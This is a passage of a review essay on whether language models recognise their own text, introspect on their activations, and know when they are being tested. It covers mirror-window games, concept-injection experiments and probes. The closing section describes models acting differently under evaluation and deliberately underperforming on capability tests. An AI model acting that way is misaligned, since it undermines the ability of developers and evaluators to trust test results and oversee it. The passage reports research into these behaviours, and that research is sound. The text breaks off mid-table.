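*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan et al., 2026) tested 21 models in several formats to find out why the earlier studies disagreed. When models judged one text at a time, their own texts and other models' texts counted equally towards the score, so a model that always answered "no" scored 50%. Models generally did better when comparing two texts than when judging one, which helps to explain why Bai's group found so little self-recognition.

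Much of the success came from models choosing the better text as their own. The researchers compared the models' ratings on a public leaderboard, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models were almost always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. A model guessing at random would be right half the time, so to do worse it has to rely on a cue that points to the wrong author.

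St. Amand and colleagues then estimated how accurate each model would be against a rival with the same rating:

| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |
| Average of 23 model configurations | 60% | 54% |

Some recognition therefore remains when the two models are about equally good. Opus 4.1 has the most convincing results in the table, since it does well in both formats. But equally rated models can still differ in answer length or accuracy, and the researchers did not control for either. A model may also like its own style more than people do, and would then often pick its own text by picking the one it liked best. When the researchers asked models which of two texts was better, the models' answers closely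 tracked their answers about authorship.

Training can make a model much better at claiming its own writing, or teach it to claim another model's. St. Amand's group trained GPT-OSS 20B to say that it had written texts by Qwen 3.0 30B. When GPT-OSS later ranked answers from several models, it placed Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average than it had before the training. GPT-OSS had learned to link Qwen's style with the answer "mine". As with the pigeons that learned to peck at dots, a subject can pass a self-recognition test without recognising itself.

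### Finding a foreign passage

*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer copy of the mark test. A model wrote a story, a second model altered part of it, and the first then tried to find the altered part. Across 36,000 stories, six leading models consistently did better than chance. They did worse with longer stories, and changes near the beginning or end were hardest to find. Success also depended heavily on which two models the researchers paired.

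The experiment again lacks an onlooker for comparison. A change of style in the middle of a story may be obvious to any careful reader, including a model that wrote neither part. If the model that wrote the original story found the changes more often than an equally capable outsider, that would be evidence that it had some particular knowledge of its own writing. The design also allows a model to alter its own story. Such an edit could serve as a sham mark, like the transparent mark under the wrasse's skin, because it would interrupt the story without introducing a foreign style.

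Another experiment tested whether a model can tell that someone else began its reply. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started the reply with "Haggis is". After finishing the reply, the model had to say whether someone had written the beginning for it. Across five topics, its probability of answering correctly ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

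The researchers then replaced what the model had stored while reading the question with what it stored when reading a direct request to describe haggis, and the model mostly stopped reporting an insertion. When they made a similar swap after the model had chosen its own topic, it wrongly reported an insertion.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares the reply with what it had intended to say. That is possible, but the swap also changes which question the model appears to be answering. A person who thought the question was about haggis would also find a reply about pizza out of place. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using two foods that are equally natural answers to the question, only one of which the model was about to choose.

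### Signatures in activations

A model might hold information about authorship that its answers don't reveal. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder had four small models summarise BBC news articles in a sentence or two. They fed each model its own summaries and ones written by people, recorded its activations, and trained a simple probe to separate the two. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scored a randomly chosen summary by the model higher than a randomly chosen human one 99% of the time, even when the probe's input left out the article. It did almost as well for a model with a billion parameters.

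However, the probe did the recognising, after the researchers had trained it on labelled examples. Its success shows that the activations differ, not that the model uses the difference. Every summary came from either the model or a person, so the probe may have learned to detect AI writing in general. A useful control would be to train the same kind of probe on a second model's activations as that model reads the first model's summaries. If this worked equally well, the signature would be in the text and available to any model that reads it.

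Ardoin and colleagues also created signatures that readers would be unlikely to notice. They ran two identical copies of a model and added a different random pattern to the activations of each while it wrote. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier could then tell which copy had written a text about 99% of the time. Here too the classifier, rather than the model, identified the writer, so the method can trace text but does not yet test self-recognition.

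Ackerman and Panickssery came closer to showing that a model uses such information. They found a direction in the chat model's activations that was more active when the model correctly recognised its own writing. They could make the model classify arbitrary texts as its own or not its own by strengthening or weakening activity in that direction as it read them. The direction therefore influences the model's answer, but it could represent something like "this sounds like me" whether or not the model wrote the text.

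### The Mirror-Window Game

Ackerman's Mirror-Window Game (2026) is designed to keep models from relying on either the label or style. In each round, the model outputs one token, usually a word, and then sees it beside a token from another source. Both appear inside the model's own turn, labelled only "Source 1" and "Source 2", so the model can't use the usual label to tell them apart. The model's own source is called the mirror and the other the window, and each keeps the same number throughout. The model has 20 rounds in which to make a single guess about which source it is.

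The model keeps no record of what it said or why, apart from the tokens on display. A model that understood this could plan ahead in two ways. It could produce something so strange that only a model trying to be noticed would choose it, then look for the source that produced it. Or it could pass itself a message over several rounds, such as "I'm", "the", "mirror". Ackerman counts these strategies as better evidence of self-awareness than a correct guess, because the model has to consider what it will and will not know later.

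Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect in the first version of the game. Ackerman then made the window harder to tell from the mirror:

| What the window showed | What could still give it away | Opus 4.6 with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that various models had chosen when simply asked for one | Another model's vocabulary | Nearly always right |
| Tokens that Opus had chosen when simply asked for one | Slightly plainer words than Opus used in the game | Still did well |
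| Tokens from Opus's earlier games, in random order | No theme connecting them | Still did well |
| Tokens from a live model continuing the pattern so far | Too much or too little coherence | Still did well |
| Copies of the mirror's tokens up to a point, then more in the same vein | Very little | Chance |
| Tokens from a second copy of Opus playing the same game | Very little | Chance |

Opus usually produced words like "Kaleidoscope" and "Luminescence" and then picked the source with the more ornate vocabulary. When both sources used such words, it chose the one whose words followed on more naturally. Without written reasoning, it failed when the window used tokens from its earlier games. Even with reasoning, its performance fell to chance against a live window when Ackerman told it that the window was another copy of itself. This fits the idea that it had been choosing the source that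 sounded like Claude, which doesn't help when both sources are Claude.

Opus chose apparently arbitrary markers in fewer than 10% of games, and they did not reliably improve its accuracy. It may have done somewhat better with them against the hardest windows, but there were at most 19 such cases in any version of the game. GPT-5.4 used strange tokens in more than 70% of games and still did no better than chance. In one game, it produced "sesquipedalian", "defenestration" and "zymoglyph", while the window showed "Serendipity", "Aurora" and "Zenith". GPT-5.4 then guessed that the window's words were its own, partly because "Aurora" seemed more like something it would say, and did not look for the unusual words it had produced. In the hundreds of games that Ackerman's team read, no model tried to pass itself a message.

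These failures tell us something about planning, but the game requires an ability that the mirror test does not. A chimpanzee can match its movements to the reflection's as it makes them, so it doesn't have to guess what it did a moment ago. The model sees two words and has nothing to match them with. The game would be trivial if the experimenter left the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt. Without that reasoning, the model has to leave clues for a later instance of itself that has no memory of the earlier turns. A subject might recognise itself in other ways and never think of leaving such clues.

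### Baselines, sham marks and untrained subjects

Gallup also observed the marked chimpanzees without a mirror, to measure how often they touched their marks anyway. The equivalent baseline for a model is how often it claims texts it did not write. In Bai's study, GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all the texts, so its correct claims are weak evidence that it recognises its own text. This baseline is easy to measure, but overall accuracy alone can hide it.

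Filling a window with Opus's own words is a control loosely comparable to a sham mark. It keeps the second source but removes the foreign vocabulary, just as a transparent mark kept the injection but removed the colour. Opus still succeeded, so Ackerman had to find and remove further cues. He could remove only those that he had noticed or that had appeared in the model's reasoning.

Base models are the closest equivalent to chimpanzees that have never seen a mirror. When shown a single text, the base version of the model Ackerman and Panickssery tested nearly always answered that it had written the text, which may mean only that it was bad at answering the question. G. and Lindsey avoided this problem by measuring entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token, as it read. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. The base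 versions of Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo-3 showed no such difference.

OLMo-3's developers released versions from several stages of post-training. After the first stage, in which the model learns from example replies, the effect appeared only when the text was in an assistant message. After the next stage, in which the model learns which replies people prefer, the effect appeared whatever label the text had, and also when it had none.

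Unlike the label, this difference in entropy is internal to the model, so it could serve as a private signal of authorship. Evidence is mixed on whether models use it. In Ackerman and Panickssery's study, a text's predictability to the model was only weakly related to whether the model classified the text as its own. G. and Lindsey also found that Llama's answers about inserted text did not depend on the activations that tracked surprise.

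Even a base model is not naive in the way those chimpanzees were, because its training text may include earlier models' writing with their names attached. It could learn to recognise its family's style from those examples, as an outside reader could.

### Recognising a style and recognising oneself

Whether a model recognises its own text can depend on the character it was playing when it wrote it. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama 3.1 70B summarise news articles while playing a librarian, a pirate and 20 other characters. The model then read the summaries in its ordinary role as an assistant and answered whether it had written them. The probability that it answered yes was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries, about the same as for those it had written as the assistant, but only 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same network had written them all. It also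 confidently answered yes for summaries written by its own base model.

When Llama judged the summaries in character, the ones it claimed as its own changed with the role. Each character claimed its own summaries with a probability of 0.78 on average. The pirate also claimed the dragon's with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. Llama's claims seem to have depended on whether a text suited the character it was playing. Predictability alone does not explain them, because Llama denied writing famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which it could predict very well.

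People can also recognise their own writing by style. A woman who finds an unsigned note may know from the handwriting that it is hers, and she might not recognise a parody she once wrote. But she can usually check her memory as well, and she knows that a parody she wrote is hers even if it isn't in her usual style. A model that recognises the assistant's style knows how it usually writes. This is knowledge about itself, but another model can learn the same thing by reading enough of its output.

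A model also can't use style to identify its own reply when the other reply was written by a copy of the same model. It would need a memory of writing the reply or a mark it had left on purpose. Opus 4.6 faced this problem in the last window of Ackerman's game and could only guess.

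## Whether a model's reports about itself come from looking inward

A model that can't reliably recognise its own text may still know a good deal about what it is. Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to test this kind of knowledge. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, covering both question answering and instruction following. Some early results, summarised in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), showed that Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and several other models were fairly good at predicting their own responses to a prompt. No model did much better than chance at predicting which of two rules it would follow when both fitted the situation equally well.

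Models can answer many factual questions about themselves from public information. A model may have learned in post-training that it is a language model, or it may find its maker's name in the developer's instructions at the start of the conversation.

These sources are less helpful for questions about how the model reached a particular answer. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its activations found that it had used many internal mechanisms, including one for sums near 92. When asked how it had done the addition, the model described steps it had not used. It may have been repeating how people say they add.

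### Habits that nobody described to the model

Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices, without describing the habit, then tested whether the models could describe it themselves. When asked about its attitude to lotteries, one of these models described itself as risk-seeking. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, mention another model from this research, which had learned to write code with security flaws and described its code as insecure.

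The models could not have copied these descriptions from the examples. But the training might have strengthened everything in the network connected with risk, which would make a model choose risky options and make it more likely to call itself "risky". It would then describe itself correctly without having checked how it makes choices. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this problem causal bypassing, where a change to the model produces both a state and an accurate report of the state, but the state does not produce the report.

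A later experiment gave a model a habit of making risky choices by adding a single fixed pattern to its activations, and the model could still describe the habit. Lindsey thinks this suggests an introspective mechanism. But if the pattern represents something like "risk", it could influence the choices and the description separately, so the result doesn't rule out that the model described the habit without looking inward.

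An accurate report is harder to explain in this way when it has to be detailed. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights, and found that it could report the weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, extended the experiment to open models, which they trained to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had a hidden weight, *p*, for each of five attributes of some product. The value of a product was *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅, where each *x* was an attribute scaled from 0 to 1. The model had to choose the product with the higher value.

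Suppose a character choosing between two washing machines gives noise a weight of −2 and price a weight of −1, and the machines are otherwise equal. A machine that scores 0.9 for noise and 0.2 for price has a value of −2.0. One that scores 0.3 for noise and 0.8 for price has a value of −1.4, so the model should choose it. Anyone who saw enough of these choices could estimate the weights. But the model had to state them in a new conversation, without seeing its earlier choices.

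The random weights matter because most of the models' reports agreed with their choices to some extent even before training. The reports and choices probably both reflected common sense about what people want from a washing machine, and common sense would not help a model report random weights.

Atkinson and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter model through its training. Early on, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report weights. Some smaller models learned to choose just as well but never learned to describe how they chose.

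The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate reporter and one inaccurate one. The components that mattered for choosing and those that mattered for reporting were more similar in the accurate models (0.34 on a similarity scale) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). This suggests that the accurate models' choices and reports had a common cause. However, all the accurate models were built on the later version of the original model and the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, and the versions could differ in other ways that affect the score.

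Even if the same knowledge produced both the model's choices and its descriptions, that knowledge would not have to be about the model itself. The model could have stored the fact that Gregor Samsa, one of the characters, dislikes noise, and used it both to choose for him and to describe his tastes, as a person can when shopping for a friend.

### Whether the model knows itself better than an onlooker

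Comparing a monkey with an onlooker that has the same evidence can help show whether the monkey is using a private signal. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, made a similar comparison between language models. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes this as a sign that the first model had information its behaviour did not reveal, but describes the wider evidence for privileged access as mixed.

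Song, Hu and Mahowald point out that a second model may be bad at predicting the first simply because the two learned from different data or tend to generalise differently. A model may be better at predicting models that are more like it, in which case it could predict itself best without introspecting.

One study tested whether models look inward when they answer questions about language. A model assigns a probability to every sentence, and it can also say whether a sentence is grammatical. If it consults its own knowledge of language when it answers, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of similar models. The researchers found no such advantage after accounting for the similarity between models.

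A model could also predict its behaviour by simulating it. Someone wondering whether she would choose tea or coffee can imagine being offered both and see which appeals to her. This gives her an advantage over an onlooker, but she has not inspected how she makes decisions. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such simulation could explain Binder's result.

An identical copy of a language model can serve as the onlooker, which was never possible in animal research. The copy could run the same simulation as the first model and predict the first model's behavior just as well as the first model can. But if researchers changed the activations of the first model alone, the copy would have no information about the change. Comparing a model with an onlooker therefore reveals more about introspection when the question concerns the model's present state than when it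 concerns its general habits.

### A dispute over the definition

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan use a broader definition of introspection, which does not require privileged access. They count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would change the probabilities of two words from 80% and 20% to 67% and 33%. They reported that a model could write a sentence and then work out its own temperature.

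In a second paper, Song and colleagues objected that an onlooker could also guess a model's temperature from its text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests by Song's group. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, models generally said that their temperature was high, whatever it actually was. When asked for a factual sentence, they generally said it was low. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could guess the temperature just as well. A model also has no obvious private source of information about its temperature, because the setting takes effect only after the network has calculated its scores for the next word.

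Song and colleagues therefore propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives the model information about its internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could run with the same computing power. The limit on computing power matters because a researcher with enough of it could find out almost anything about a model's activations.

The same disagreement would arise over a monkey that declines a test because it notices its own hesitation. The broader definition would seem to count this as introspective, because the monkey's uncertainty causes the hesitation, but Hampton treats hesitation as a public cue. The broader definition helps us ask whether a model's reports are accurate for the right reasons, but only the narrower one distinguishes a private signal from a public cue.

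### Learning to report activations

Ji-An and colleagues tried to test directly whether models can report their activations. They adapted neurofeedback, a method in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers showed a model sentences about good and bad behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. The label depended on the model's activations along one chosen direction as it read the sentence. After enough examples, the model could often predict the label for a new sentence.

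The label came from the activations, but the model may not have needed to use them. If the chosen direction separates moral from immoral behaviour, a model can work out that kind sentences get a 1 and cruel ones a 0. Singh and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the moral labels before they calculated the direction. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

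Ji-An's group had also used directions with no obvious meaning, and models could report some of these too. Singh's group trained a simple classifier to predict the labels for these directions from the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them in context. The classifier did at least as well as the model, so someone who saw only the words would have had enough information to match the model's performance.

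The same problem affects *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), in which models were asked to report the relative strength of two competing beliefs. The prompt might contradict something the model had learned, for instance by saying that the capital of France is Rome. Singh's group could predict this relative strength from the names alone about as well as the models could, or better.

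These controls show that the models could have succeeded without introspection, but not that they cannot introspect. An arbitrary direction in a network may play no role in the model's behavior, so a model that cannot report on one might still be able to introspect, just as a person who could not report the activity of a random set of neurons might still know whether she remembered a name.

### Learning to control them

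In another task, Ji-An and colleagues asked the model to write a sentence that would produce a given label, and it often succeeded. But if the example sentences labelled 1 are all kind, the model can write another kind sentence and produce activations that match the label without looking inward.

Aoki and colleagues prevented this by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on its activations and tried to raise it, without being told how the researchers calculated it. The score rewarded activations associated with positive feeling in one condition, rewarded the opposite in another, and was random in a third.

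In one test, the activations became more positive in all three conditions, so the feedback could not have been the main cause. Without the random scores, the researchers might have mistaken this drift for control. Across four models and three sets of sentences, feedback had some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports similar results for ten models, three of which showed small but significant control when the sentence was fixed.

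Models do better when the instructions name what they should represent. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly than when he told them not to think about it. Both instructions contained the word, so the difference is not just a result of seeing it. But reading an instruction to think about aquariums may be enough to activate the concept, without any monitoring.

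### Inserting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment gives the model a state that an observer could not infer from the text. He recorded the model's activations in response to a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents bread. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activations as it read the question and replied.

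The prompt was the same with and without the insertion, so the model could not use it to work out which kind of trial it was in. The model might still have started talking about bread and then inferred from its own words that something had happened. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

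Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, did this on about 20% of trials at the best strength and location. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one. Most insertions went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the model incoherent. Opus noticed random patterns only when Lindsey made them much stronger, and even then it noticed just 9 out of 100.

He also asked Opus whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining injected thoughts. It said yes on 42% of trials with an insertion and 20% of trials without one, but only 2 of its 50 replies with an insertion suggested that it had recognised the concept. So the explanation seems to have helped it considerably.

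In a related experiment, Lindsey wrote a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he inserted the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. Inserting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to use something it computed before the reply. That could be a plan to say "bread", or just a representation of bread as relevant.

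### Whether the insertion simply produces a "yes"

Inserting a pattern might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by inserting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no. The model did not say yes more often.

But this control could miss a general bias towards "yes". Suppose a model has a 1% chance of saying it detects an injected thought when there is none, and a 0.01% chance of saying yes to an obviously false question about geography. If injecting a thought multiplies the odds of "yes" by 50 in both cases, the chances become 34% and 0.5%. The model would appear to detect injected thoughts, and the geography question would barely reveal the bias. The model would also have a better than one-in-three chance of making no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

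Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that Victor Godet examined the probabilities of a model's answers. In one Mistral model, injecting a thought made "yes" more likely by about the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or something unrelated, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) likewise found that a general shift towards "yes" explains part of the apparent detection of injected thoughts.

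In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models from Qwen and Llama, using 821 concepts. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen detected up to 54% of insertions and Llama up to 32%, depending on where they were made. Neither model reported an insertion when there was none. On ordinary questions, insertions mostly made "yes" less likely relative to "no", so the general push toward "yes" that Godet found does not occur in every model.

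The researchers also asked questions closer to the original one. For example, they told Qwen that they could give it the feeling of having hands, and would do so on half the trials. At one setting, when Qwen had received an unrelated insertion, it said it could feel its hands 29% of the time. At the same setting, it said yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it said yes to either of these questions, which suggests some real detection. But a large share of its positive answers could still come from the framing of the question.

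In another control, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen and Llama whether a different model had received an injected thought. At many locations, injections made the models say yes about as often as when the question was about themselves. At others, the models said yes much less often, which Lederman and Mahowald at first took as evidence that they had direct access to their own states. The researchers withdrew that interpretation after noticing that the question about the other model was much longer. When they asked the models about themselves in an equally long prompt, the rate of yes answers was also low.

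The models were much worse at naming the concept than at detecting it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. When the insertion stopped before Qwen began its reply, Qwen detected about as many insertions but mentioned the right concept less often, especially if the insertion had been in the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has changed but not what, and then guess. Such a signal could still be introspective in Hampton's sense, since he allows for signals that carry no content.

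### Saying where the insertion was

Researchers can avoid the problem with "yes" answers by asking the model where a concept was inserted. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed models ten words and inserted a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". A general push towards saying that something had happened would not be enough for the model to pick the right position out of ten.

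| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when there was no insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |

A model that chose positions at random would be right 10% of the time. The scores are probably higher than they would be for ordinary concepts, because the researchers used the 300 concepts that the models had located most accurately in earlier trials. The answers also depended on the position labels. Llama gave far more false reports when the researchers shuffled the digits than when they kept them in order. Even so, a general push towards "yes" cannot explain these results.

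A model's reports about itself may not require much self-monitoring. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had models with 32 billion parameters read nine sentences, and inserted patterns into the models' activations at one of them. The final base model identified the right sentence 90% of the time at the most favourable setting, but only 38% of the time when the patterns were inserted a few layers later. At the favourable setting, a probe of the model's activations could find the right sentence 99% of the time.

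A probe also did better than chance on an untrained network. It was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% when the researchers shuffled the probe's training answers. The insertion was four times the size of the model's typical activations, and passing it through the network left a trace at the end of the prompt. A trained model still has to use that trace to answer, but it may not need a general ability to inspect its own processing, just as someone can notice a sudden loud ringing in her ears without being able to tell which of her memories are reliable.

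### Noticing something unusual

Singh and colleagues argue that models may be detecting any unusual state rather than an injected thought specifically. They added trials in which the activations were left unchanged but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers let the models answer that the prompt had influenced them, neither model could reliably tell these trials from those with a real injection.

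This is a serious objection to the claim that models recognise insertions as such, but a weaker one to the claim that they monitor themselves. The prompt may have put the model into an unusual state, in which case its report was right about the state but wrong about the cause. A person can likewise notice that she is anxious and be mistaken about why. Singh and colleagues themselves say that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

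They add that a model could follow a simple rule, reporting an alteration whenever its activations were unusually large, without representing the state as its own. Like the fuel gauge, this rule would still meet the weaker standard of procedural metacognition, at least for this one state. But in the experiment with the prompt, an onlooker could sometimes predict the model's report from the text, so not every report of an injected thought comes from a private signal.

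### How models detect an insertion

Macar and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B internally detects insertions. Their results are also relevant to the idea that some concepts merely push the model towards "yes". If detection depended on a single direction in the activations, reversing a pattern that pushed the model towards "yes" would push it towards "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily, subtracted one from the other, and inserted the result, first as it was and then with its sign reversed. For 23% of the pairs, Gemma reported an injected thought both times.

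They traced detection to two groups of features, which are patterns that a separate program finds in a model's activations. One group, which they call gates, makes the answer "no" more likely and is most active when nothing has been inserted. The other group responds to many different insertions and suppresses the gates, and if it suppresses them enough, the model answers "yes".

The gates seem to develop largely during post-training. The base model said yes just as often without an insertion as with one:

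| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Said yes with an insertion | Said yes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 40% | 42% |
| After post-training | 11% | 0% |
| After post-training, with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 64% | 7% |

The last row suggests that the model often failed to report insertions it could have detected. Post-training may have taught it to deny having thoughts, much as it may have taught GPT-5 not to claim its own text. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model detected only 0.3% of insertions made earlier in the conversation. Macar's group reports that the figure rose to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection could work. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about that state.

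A difference in tasks could explain why the base model failed while Rubin's base model succeeded. A base model that answers yes too readily will do badly when asked whether there was an insertion, but it could still locate the insertion when the question assumes there was one.

### Comparison with experiments on monkeys' brains

Macar's group also disabled the gates one by one, and with enough of them disabled, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers then began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, and left the model to name the concept. Its success at naming the concept fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Like inactivating part of the monkeys' frontal cortex, disabling the gates damaged the judgment much more than the information it was about.

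The gates are easier to interpret than a region of cortex, because the researchers could also measure what made them more or less active. But the monkeys were judging their memories of pictures they had seen, while Gemma was judging a disturbance that never occurs in normal use. A closer comparison would be to disable the gates while a model decides whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate. If the gates help the model monitor its own knowledge, disabling them should make it worse at choosing which questions to pass, but not at answering questions.

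Some evidence suggests that the same machinery can report more ordinary states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals that arise in their own activations. A model can report accurately by relying on something that merely accompanies the signal, so the researchers altered the signals during training to make the models rely on the signals themselves. Components that detect anomalies also helped produce these reports. But the models were specially trained, so the result does not show that an ordinary model uses those components to monitor itself.

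## Whether a model knows that it is being tested

Developers test a language model before release to predict how it will behave when people use it. The prediction can fail if the model can tell a test from ordinary use (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently when tested. A driving examiner has the same problem with a candidate who slows down only when the examiner is in the car.

A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench*. According to Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model behaved as intended, because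 the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

A model has to infer from what it reads whether it is being tested, because this depends on where a prompt comes from and why someone sent it, not on an internal state like a weak memory. Anyone else who reads the same prompt can make the same inference, so evaluation awareness does not require a private signal. Researchers need to find out whether the model responds to evidence about the purpose of a prompt or only to surface cues that tests happen to share, and whether its conclusion affects its behaviour.

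### Sorting transcripts

Much of the later work builds on *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, which Joe Needham and colleagues published in 2025. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Some transcripts were chat conversations, and others recorded agents, models that carry out longer tasks with tools, for example by writing and running code.

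The researchers scored each model by the area under the curve, or AUC (also written AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Suppose a model puts the probability of a test at 95%, 80% and 65% for three tests, and at 70% and 55% for two real conversations. The test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks the transcripts, not how often its yes-or-no answers would be right. If this model said yes whenever it put the probability above 50%, it would call all five transcripts tests and be wrong about both real conversations.

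The best of Needham's models scored about 0.83 on the full set, and Li and colleagues report a top score of 0.95 on agent transcripts alone. How models compare with people depends on the transcripts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) compares the best model's 0.83 with 0.92 for people. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the chat conversations alone, people scored only 0.819, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.789 and GPT-4.1 0.760. The appropriate human baseline for later models tested on the chat conversations is therefore 0.819 rather than 0.92.

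These scores show that the transcripts contain evidence of their origin and that models can use it when asked. But the models read finished conversations and answered a question about tests, which is different from suspecting, during a task, a test that nobody has mentioned.

Newer models generally do better. Li and colleagues assembled an updated set of 746 transcripts and asked 12 models up to five closed questions about each. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

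One study found a surface cue that earlier work had overlooked, much as people had overlooked the head movements that guided Clever Hans. Six models judged how much real conversations looked like tests. One of the same six had written the replies in each conversation, and every judge thought that the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 looked least like tests. Since all the conversations were real, it should not have mattered which model wrote the replies, but this explained 11% of the variation in the scores. If most of the real conversations in a study came from Claude and most of the tests from other models, a judge could tell them apart partly by recognising Claude's style.

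### Separating purpose from format

Many tests for language models look alike, so a model can recognize them by their format, much as Natua could recognize difficult tones by their pitch. Standard benchmarks, the question sets that developers use to compare models, consist largely of multiple-choice questions and neatly worded school problems. People chatting with a model rarely write that way. A probe that separates benchmark questions from chat messages may therefore have learned only to detect lettered options.

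Devbunova tested this by crossing context (test or real use) with format (benchmark or conversation). It was hard to find prompts for the two unusual combinations. For real use in benchmark format, Devbunova took messages people had sent to a chatbot and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them as benchmark questions. For instance, a message asking why bread goes stale faster in the fridge might become a question about staling with four possible answers. For tests in conversational format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

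The standard probe learned only from the two ordinary combinations. Devbunova trained it on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and chose users' messages of about the same length as the benchmark questions so that length would not give them away. The retrained probe learned from all four combinations, so format was no longer a reliable sign of context. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test:

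| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
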